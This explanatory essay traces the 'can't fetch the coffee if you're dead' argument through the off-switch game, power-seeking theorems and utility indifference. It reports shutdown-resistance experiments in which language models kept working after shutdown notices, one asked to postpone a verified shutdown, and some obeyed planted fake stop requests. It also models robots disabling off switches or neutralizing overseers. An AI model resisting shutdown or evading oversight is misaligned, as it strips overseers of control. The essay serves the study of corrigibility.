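# From "You Can't Fetch the Coffee If You're Dead" to the Off-Switch Game

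## What does "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" mean, and where does it come from?

"You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is a line by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. It means that a machine with almost any goal, even one as harmless as fetching coffee, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can do nothing more towards that goal once it is off.

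The argument belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. If the argument is right, a capable enough machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off, which weakens the common reply that someone can always pull the plug. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, built a small mathematical model called the off-switch game, in which a robot that is unsure what its human wants can have a reason to leave the switch alone.

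### The argument step by step

Russell's slides for a talk called *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* set the argument out as a syllogism. The robot must fetch the coffee; it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead; therefore it must disable its off switch. (A last line, played for laughs, has it Taser the other customers in Starbucks.) That is enough for a slide, but it leaves some premises unspoken. At full length the argument runs:

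1. The machine takes whichever action it expects to do most for its objective.
2. Its objective is to bring the coffee, and nothing else counts.
3. If someone switches it off on the way, it does not bring the coffee.
4. Someone might do that. The machine can foresee it, and can make it less likely at little cost to the errand.
5. So the machine has a reason to make it less likely, for example by disabling its off switch.

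The list includes neither a fear of death nor a survival instinct. Russell wrote in Scientific American (*Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, June 2016) that a machine would wish to preserve itself because it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or because humans put it there. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a robot that is completely indifferent between life and death, which must still avoid death wherever death would keep it from its goal. The computer scientist Ernest Davis turned this into comic verse. In *The Parable of the Robot and the Milk*, a robot that "cared nothing for self-preservation" goes out for a quart of milk, freezes every moving device within five hundred miles so that nothing can run it over, and breaks its owner's neck when he reaches for the switch.

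Premise 1 is shorthand for a standard theory of rational choice, and the rest of this report uses three terms from it. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, such as 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. A *probability distribution* describes beliefs by dividing 100% among the possibilities. The robot might give 10% to someone switching it off on the way and 90% to nobody doing so. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

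Suppose the robot can disable the switch before setting out, with a 1% risk of damaging itself and failing the errand. The expected utility of doing so is 0.99, which is higher than 0.9, so the robot disables the switch. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *c* is the chance that tampering ruins the errand, the robot tampers whenever *p* is larger than *c*, because 1 − *c* is then larger than 1 − *p*. If tampering carries no risk, even a one-in-a-million chance of a shutdown is enough. The result depends on premise 2. If the utility function subtracted 0.2 for a disabled switch, the expected utility of tampering would be 0.79, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

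In a podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gave the physicist Sean Carroll the usual argument for expecting a machine to choose this way. Someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage will pay a little for each swap, and after three payments will have the pizza they started with. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences avoid this and a few similar faults behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This behavior need not involve calculation. For example, it is rational for an eyelid to shut before a finger reaches the eye, but no calculation takes place. Russell added that neither people nor machines are fully rational in this sense, since finding the best action is often far beyond any computer. This limitation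 doesn't undermine the coffee argument, because working out that a switched-off robot delivers nothing takes very little computing.

### Turing's power supply and Omohundro's chess robot

Russell and his co-authors trace the worry to Alan Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which BBC radio broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. Most of the talk defends the idea that a digital computer could deserve to be called a brain. Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, by which he meant people's dislike of the idea. He said that a thinking machine might outthink us, and that even if we could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and thought that the newer danger, if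 it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

His subject in that passage is humiliation. He leaves open whether people could keep the machines subservient, but he gives no reason why they might fail and never suggests in the talk that a machine would resist. Later readers of the passage raised the question of whether the switch would work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the passage on their first page and then ask how hard it would be to switch a machine off.

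The AI researcher Steve Omohundro supplied the reason a machine would resist being turned off. He spoke in Memphis on 3 March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad rather than specialized abilities. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that even chess machines could be dangerous. A chess robot that is off plays no more games, so it would rate any action that lets people turn it off very low, and it "will act strongly to try and prevent that". By the same reasoning, the robot would copy itself onto other machines and take resources. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

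For the robot in this story, staying on is an *instrumental goal*, one that an agent adopts because it helps it achieve another goal. In the same sense, a traveller who wants to see a friend in another city wants a train ticket, but no longer wants it if the friend comes to visit instead. Omohundro called such goals "drives". Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an account of the theory on his website, defines drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

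That "unless" makes the claim much milder than the one in the Memphis talk. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, though he thought them irrelevant to most real systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to advice: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, you should try to stay on. So the same thought has circulated both as a prediction that the robot will resist and as a recommendation that it should. Russell usually speaks of an "incentive", which is the word the premises support, because an incentive is a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

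### The view that a machine resists only if someone builds it to

Many people found the idea absurd, though Omohundro noted that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. He recalled audience members standing up red in the face to shout at him, and critics who called the argument anthropomorphic or said it applied only to evolved creatures.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave a calmer version in a September 2015 email interview, published by Business Insider as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. Asked about common misconceptions, he named the belief that if AIs have emotions, these will be the same as ours. "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc.," he wrote. He thought machines would have such destructive emotions only if people built them in, and he did not see why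 anyone would want to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite this interview for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. LeCun's claim was narrower, since he was talking about emotions and never mentioned an off switch. Even if he is entirely right about instincts, the coffee robot would still disable its switch, because the argument doesn't assume the robot has any instincts. The argument shows that "it will not resist" doesn't follow from "nobody built in a wish to survive". Russell and LeCun debated this point directly in 2019.

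*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a later restatement of the sceptical view from Human Progress, repeats the complaint about treating machines like evolved animals. It adds the stronger objection that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. This challenges premise 2, which gives the machine one unconditional goal.

### Russell's phrase

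Russell took the argument from Omohundro and credited him. In December 2014 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported, in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, that Russell had singled out Omohundro's arguments as among the more substantial ones. An undated set of Russell's slides from around that time, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, lists "continued existence" among the things that improve the odds of success for any primary goal. The slides use calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer as sample goals, but not yet fetching coffee.

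The coffee line appears in Russell's slides for a 2016 talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, in a list of reasons people give for not worrying. One reason is "Don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation", which is much the same opinion that LeCun had voiced the year before. Russell replies on the slide that death isn't bad per se; it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead.

The *Scientific American* article came out in June of the same year. It describes a robot with "the sole directive of fetching coffee", which would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even exterminate anyone who might interfere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the slogan to this article, but the exact words are not in it. The closest sentence is about a machine that cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead. The slides give no month, so it is unclear whether the talk or the article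 came first, and Russell may well have used the line aloud before either.

By January 2017 the wording had settled. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) uses the line twice, first beside self-preservation in the list of instrumental goals and again under the heading "The off-switch problem", a few lines before a theorem. Russell's workshop slides from the same month put Turing's remark about the power supply directly before the line. Later that year he used it in a TED talk for a general audience, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. In his example, the machine asks itself how it might fail to fetch the coffee and answers that someone might switch it off. He told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be that line, and said it was the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on its crew.

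In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses the coffee robot to make a broader criticism of giving machines fixed objectives. According to *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the goal of serving coffee carries a hidden subgoal of staying on, and the surest way for the robot to stay on is to disable its off switch, which leaves people unable to control it.

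People do not give each other objectives of that kind. Russell told Carroll that a passenger who says "take me to the airport" does not mean no matter what. If an earthquake has brought down the Bay Bridge, the passenger does not want a 200-mile detour that gets them there an hour after the flight has left. Slides by Russell (2019) similarly treat "fetch some coffee" as a hint that coffee is worth more to the speaker than the robot would otherwise have guessed, other things being equal. On that reading, premise 2 misdescribes the request.

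### What would make a machine accept the switch?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a thought experiment built to draw out an intuitive judgment an *intuition pump*. His best-known use of the term was to criticize John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook, and most readers feel sure that he understands nothing. The coffee robot works in a similar way. Readers see at once that the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, but the example doesn't show how strong that reason is or what might outweigh it.

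Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. A corrigible coffee robot would stop when its owner reached for the switch, and would not have taped over the switch beforehand. The coffee argument explains why a robot with a fixed goal may not be corrigible, but it doesn't explain how to build one that is.

After Russell's TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether one could simply hardwire a machine to comply whenever any human tried to switch it off. Russell called that a terrible idea and gave the example of a self-driving car with a five-year-old passenger.

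Rewarding the robot for being off does not work either. If coffee is worth 1 to the robot and being off is worth 2, it presses its own switch and nobody gets coffee. If being off is worth a half, it stops people from using the switch, as before. If the two are worth exactly the same, it has no preference, and so no reason to keep the switch working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work by Nate Soares and others on adjusting a utility function in this way achieved indifference at best. The remaining problem is how to give a robot that maximizes expected utility its own reason to leave the decision to a person, but only when the person is fit to decide.

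## Does the coffee argument hold, and for which machines?

The coffee argument holds for any machine that meets a few conditions, which the earlier example shows. Coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and a 10% chance of a shutdown lowers its expected utility to 0.9. Let *c* be the utility the robot would lose by disabling the switch, perhaps through a risk of damage, as before, or lost time.

The robot disables the switch exactly when *c*, the penalty for doing so, is below 0.1. With a penalty of 0.03, it gains 0.07 overall by disabling the switch. With a penalty of 0.2, it would lose 0.1 overall, so it leaves the switch alone.

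The argument therefore needs five things to be true of the robot:

- It knows about the switch. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at 0, tampering gains it nothing, and any cost is too high.
- It can affect the switch. If tampering works only half the time, the gain falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and so does the highest cost worth paying.
- It plans ahead. The cost comes now and the coffee comes later. A robot that discounts by 10% for every minute of delay values a cup ten minutes away at about 0.35, so it will pay no more than 0.035 to protect it.
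- It counts only the coffee. If it also cares about obeying its owner, disobedience adds to *c*.
- Interfering is cheap. If the switch is behind a locked door on the far side of the building, *c* may well be above 0.1.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell expects machines to protect themselves given "more or less *any* definite objective", which leaves room for exceptions. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, draws attention to the "more or less", because a machine whose main goal is to be off doesn't need to stay on to achieve it.

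### Russell and LeCun in 2019

Russell put a version of this problem to Yann LeCun in 2019. LeCun and his co-author Tony Zador had just published a short article in Scientific American, which argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate with it. A long Facebook thread followed, and a forum post preserves it as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. (*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different goals make the same means useful, staying on among them.)

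Russell's example was a toy *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell said that nobody could answer this point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation". He is right about the model. Pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so *c* is 0 and any chance of a shutdown is enough to make pressing it part of the best plan.

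LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without including safeguards and a way to add more later. He added that any machine can be physically attacked, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. He compared Russell's point to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but gives no reason to think anyone would leave out the brakes.

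LeCun's point about delivery is correct for a single errand, since a shutdown afterwards doesn't affect the robot's goal. But a robot that brings coffee every morning always has another delivery to make. Physical attack and the second machine both give a robot more to lose by interfering or make interference less likely to work. So does the retaliation that Zador says a robot would invite by killing people. Russell compared Zador's reply to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Still, anyone applying the model to real machines has to say what they would lose by interfering, and the toy example assumes they would lose nothing.

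The safeguards are LeCun's best reply, because they give the robot something to value besides the coffee. But it is hard to say how large a safeguard should be. The earlier penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch is enough while the chance of a shutdown is 10%. When the owner walks towards the switch and the chance rises to 90%, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.1 and disabling it is worth 0.8, so the penalty no longer deters the robot. For unforeseen cases, LeCun proposed adding terms to the objective as problems appeared. A robot that cares only about its present goal has the same reason to block that change as to disable the switch, since with a different goal it might not fetch the coffee.

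LeCun and Russell also disagreed about Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier, and gave this as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. The correction did work, but LeCun also said in the thread that AI systems of the time could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned, so the case provides little evidence about correcting a machine that can plan.

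Yoshua Bengio thought the main question was whether people can handle the gap between what they want and the objectives they give to machines. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of success satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

### How many goals favor staying on?

The AI researcher Alexander Turner agreed with much of what Russell and Bengio said, but in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* he complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given an environment and some beliefs about what the agent's goal might be. The coffee problem settles this question for one goal, but extending the conclusion to almost any goal requires some way of counting goals.

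In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep the environment fixed and vary the *reward function*, which assigns a reward to each state. Being off is a state that the agent can never leave. The paper counts reward functions by taking any one of them and shuffling which state gets which reward, so "most reward functions" means most of these shuffles.

Suppose a robot can settle permanently in the kitchen, in the hall or in the off state, and the rewards for these are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The off state has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the robot does best by settling somewhere else. With a hundred states and a different reward for each, the off state comes first in one out of every hundred orders. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind that also covers environments involving chance. They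 apply it to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends in a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's score.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

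Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ is the weight it gives to a reward one step later. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

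The shutdown theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless run. A single cup of coffee adds nothing to such an average, so the theorem does not cover the one-off errand LeCun had in mind. It also assumes the agent has found the best possible policy, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to still hold but do not prove it. They also grant that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so real reward functions are not chosen at random.

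### Gallow's even odds and Thorstad's Dreamland

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow begins *Instrumental Divergence* by noting that an "incentive" can be something that would be useful to have or something that is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't pursuing it because that would take too much time and would probably fail. In the coffee problem, a guarantee against shutdown is always worth 0.1 to the robot, but it is worth pursuing only if *c* is less than 0.1. Gallow's own example is a robot whose goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Unlike the robot in Davis's verse, it has no reason to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the milk.

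He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than any other to please her. Her liking for each outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and is independent of her liking for the others. If she faces a single choice between two acts, such as disabling a switch and leaving it alone, the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative, so she is equally likely to choose either. With three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

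Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. The last of these is close to what Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow does not think it amounts to a bias towards survival, and he concludes that we should not give better than even odds that Sia's choices will promote her survival. The bias towards leaving less to chance might even count against survival for a very disruptive agent, since such an agent could leave more to chance by staying alive.

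Gallow's result and the Pac-Man result differ largely because they count different things. Turner and colleagues assign one reward to being off and many to staying on, and an agent that stays on can later choose the best of them. Gallow's simplest cases involve a single choice, and he lets Sia's preferences depend on how an outcome came about as well as on the outcome itself. Neither approach affects the argument about the original coffee robot, because its designers gave it its goal. Gallow weakens the generalization from that robot to machines with almost any goal.

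Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the counting by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the three-place example, splitting the off state into five varieties of dream gives seven places to settle, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in five shuffles out of seven. If a sensible agent would treat all those dreams as much the same, the number of states should not have mattered in the original argument either. Otherwise, designers could solve the problem by offering the agent Dreamland.

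This is a strong objection to reading the count as a probability. Thorstad's other complaints mostly concern a bigger claim, that machines will seize enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He objects, for example, that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers or the agent's moral understanding. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across a road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad extends the criticism to the leading defenses of instrumental convergence and finds none strong enough to support the bigger claim. Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He formalizes the idea that power is useful for many goals and finds at least some truth in it, but thinks it might predict little.

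### Human welfare as the goal

One can argue for a broad range of goals without counting them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) starts with a machine that treats its goal as settled, so it does not take a human override as evidence about what the goal should be or as a correction of its own mistakes. If the goal takes time to achieve, the possibility of an override lowers the result this machine can expect, by 0.1 in the coffee problem. Clark calls the value of reducing that possibility an incentive when some action would reduce it for a net gain, and a regret when no action would. The coffee robot has an incentive when *c* is 0.03 and only a regret when *c* is 0.2.

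This argument does not assume that goals are drawn at random, so Gallow's even odds do not refute it. Clark accepts, though, that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

The paper's new argument is that a machine whose goal is human welfare might still neutralize the few people who can stop it, even though killing everyone would defeat that goal. Suppose that ten people in a population of a thousand hold the veto. If the machine ruined the lives of all ten, it would lose only about 1% of total welfare. On Clark's account, this loss deters the machine only if the veto holders' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that the machine would gain by neutralizing them. If it would gain 10%, at least a hundred of the thousand people would have to hold the veto.

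That calculation assumes that welfare adds up from person to person, that the harm stops with the overseers, and that the most the machine could achieve equals the population's total welfare. Clark assumes the last without evidence. The calculation also fails for a machine that expects people to catch its errors, because it loses those corrections if it escapes oversight, however few overseers there are. So the argument is best read as a warning about machines that are already sure of their goal and their own competence. Clark says there is disagreement about how common such machines are.

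### Shutdown tests on language models

A separate problem is how to extend the argument from ideal agents to trained ones. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to do this in 2023 by assuming that a machine is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that what a model learns carries over to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

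Experiments on language models give some direct evidence. Thorstad describes one, published in 2026, in which Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received notice that its next request for a problem would run a script to switch it off. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

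Instructions strongly affected whether the models resisted shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer instruction that shutdown came first, even if it interrupted the task, left Grok 4 at 67%. Grok 4 fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

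Critics attribute the models' resistance to ambiguous instructions. The models had a job to finish and, in the original version, no instruction to allow the shutdown, so they may have interpreted the task as requiring them to carry on. Thorstad reports that in 2025 a DeepMind team repeated the test on three leading models with stronger and clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared entirely when the team explained how to comply, and also when it gave the reason for the shutdown, which was to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the resistance had come from a drive to survive for its own sake, that reason should have provoked it. Ambiguity is a good explanation for the behavior of GPT-5 and o3, but a weaker one for Grok 4, which still resisted in two thirds of runs after the experimenters had said which instruction took priority.

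The coffee argument predicts that a robot that counts only the coffee would have more reason to prevent a shutdown after a clear warning, because it would learn that a shutdown was more likely. Most of these models instead prevented shutdown less often when clearly warned, which suggests that they were weighing one instruction against another rather than maximizing the number of solved problems regardless of instructions.

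In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary work instead of a purpose-built puzzle. They cut off recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks at random points, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator.

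With that check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers (SWE-chat), and 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2). Biyani and colleagues also ran the command-line tasks without signatures. In a further test, they planted a fake request to stop in a file or query result that the model read while working. The correct response was to ignore it.

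| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

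Much of the apparent resistance therefore depends on whether a model can verify who sent a request. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests and none of those it could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the fakes. A model that obeys every request to stop gives control to anyone who can get text into its input, much as Russell's self-driving car would if it obeyed its five-year-old passenger.

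Doubt about the sender does not explain all the failures. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Between 12% and 26% of failures on the three collections included a statement that the task should come first. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but still asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. This resembles the coffee argument, though a stated reason may not be the real cause, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified included no reason.

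Such tests are evidence about whether today's models meet the conditions of the coffee argument, which covers only machines that do. A model that complies does not refute the argument, because it may not maximize expected utility or may value following instructions, and resistance does not confirm it, because the model may have misread the request. A closer test would vary the chance of a shutdown and how much the model would lose by preventing it, and check whether resistance changes as the arithmetic predicts.

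Agents trained to maximize a simple reward are more like the coffee robot. Conitzer cites an experiment in which trainers rewarded game-playing agents only for curiosity. Death only sent the agents back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because they had already seen the start too many times.

Evaluations that measure only how an agent responds to a request to stop also miss the behavior Russell described, in which the robot acts in advance to avoid being switched off. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.

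## How was the argument turned into a game between a human and a robot?

The off-switch game is easiest to understand through a simpler model that does not work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student at Berkeley, explained both in the summer of 2016, in a talk at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

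In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the work grew out of a paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and others, most of them at MIRI, and out of Russell's discussions of AI risk with colleagues. Those colleagues kept bringing up the off switch and did not accept what seemed to the Berkeley group a fairly clear point about incentives. The point was easy to put in English and, he said, "frankly not that hard to show with math".

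In *The Off Switch*, the slides for the talk, Hadfield-Menell has a fictional researcher called Sarah make the colleagues' reply that people can always pull the plug. He grants that off switches raise ordinary engineering problems, such as the expense of stopping a system and the difficulty of telling when to stop it. His model leaves these out and covers only a machine that might act to prevent its own shutdown.

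He wanted a robot that was both corrigible and *functional*. His abstract, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, calls an agent functional if it can perform non-trivial tasks. Without the second requirement, the problem is trivial, because a robot that immediately switches itself off never resists anyone.

### The human as a random event

In the simpler model, the human is part of the robot's environment, like the weather. The robot can disable its switch and fetch the coffee, switch itself off, or set out with the switch still working. If it leaves the switch working, the human presses it with a fixed probability *P*. The value of leaving the switch alone is then

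*P* × (value of being off) + (1 − *P*) × (value of the coffee).

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger one. If coffee is worth 1 and *P* is 0.1, the robot's options have the following values.

| Value of being off | Disable the switch | Leave it alone | Switch itself off | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Disables the switch |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | Switches itself off |
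| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Has no preference |

Changing *P* does not help. If being off is worth 2, coffee is worth 1 and the human is 90% likely to press the switch, leaving it alone is worth 1.9, which is still less than 2. By leaving the switch alone, the robot gains *P* × (off − coffee) over disabling it, and (1 − *P*) × (coffee − off) over switching itself off. Whenever one of these gains is positive, the other is negative. So unless the two values are equal, the robot is either incorrigible, because it does best by disabling the switch, or useless, because it does best by switching itself off.

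There is no penalty for disabling the switch here. A large enough penalty would again make the robot leave the switch alone, but only to avoid the penalty. The robot would be just as willing to let a coin toss decide whether it stays on as to let the human decide.

Hadfield-Menell blames the kind of instruction the robot receives. A designer includes an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want to use it. But to write a reward function, she has to decide in advance whether being off is worth 0, 1 or 2.

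One repair he considers is a penalty for a robot that presses its own switch. Suppose being off is worth 2, and the robot loses 1.5 if it does the pressing. Switching itself off is now worth 0.5, so leaving the switch alone, at 1.1, is the best of the three options. But the robot still does better if somebody else switches it off. If it can raise *P* to 0.9 by frightening the customers, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.9. The designer must then penalize frightening people, and whatever the robot might try after that. Hadfield-Menell objects that she would need a blacklist of every bad action.

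Another fix is to make the robot believe that a shutdown will happen exactly when it should. He asks why the robot would need an off switch if this belief were true. If the belief is false, the robot has a wrong model of the world.

### Paying the robot to be indifferent

That leaves the bottom row of the table, where the robot has no preference. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had examined a way to keep a robot in that row. They wanted a utility function that would meet five conditions:

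1. The robot shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other machines only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the robot acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the robot acts again. The robot has a normal utility function *U*<sub>N</sub>, which might count cups of coffee, and a shutdown utility function *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards it for stopping. The researchers prove that if stopping yields too little utility, the robot will accept some loss to keep the button from being pressed. If stopping yields too much, the robot will accept some loss to get the button pressed, and might deliberately cause harm to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

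Setting the two payoffs equal at the start isn't enough, because the value of carrying on can change. If the robot learns that it can bring two cups instead of one, it has a reason to avoid shutdown again. *Utility indifference*, a technique devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment to match. After a press the robot receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*<sub>1</sub>:

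*f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*<sub>1</sub>].

The first term gives the robot what it would have expected to get without the press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. If coffee is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, the correction is 1. If the robot finds it can bring two cups, the correction rises to 2. The robot therefore won't give up any coffee to change the chance of a press. If a press comes, the robot shuts down, because the correction is already fixed by then and only *U*<sub>S</sub> can still vary.

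But such a robot chooses its first action exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a wire in the switch comes loose, and fixing it would delay the coffee slightly, lowering its value from 1 to 0.99. The robot leaves the wire loose. Adding a penalty to *U*<sub>S</sub> for failing to stop, say −100, has no effect, because the correction rises to 101 and the total is 1 again. Soares and colleagues give the example of a robot that writes control software for heavy building machinery but makes no effort to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button, which breaks the fourth condition.

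The robot may also fail in a stranger way, by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The robot could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads. Since the robot evaluates its plans as if the button will stay unpressed, it values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". It breaks the third condition, and a robot that dismantles a similar arm set to press on heads breaks the second.

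They thought this second fault might be fixable with a different kind of conditional reasoning, and later work supports them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares utility indifference with *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent robot plans for two worlds, one in which someone has set the button to "pressed" and one in which someone has set it to "unpressed", and ignores its own influence on which of them comes about. The robot learns nothing about the coin from a button set this way, so it gains nothing from the arm. It also has a reason to mend the wire, because it gives weight to the world where it has to stop. According to Carey and Everitt, it still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so she may not press the button when she should.

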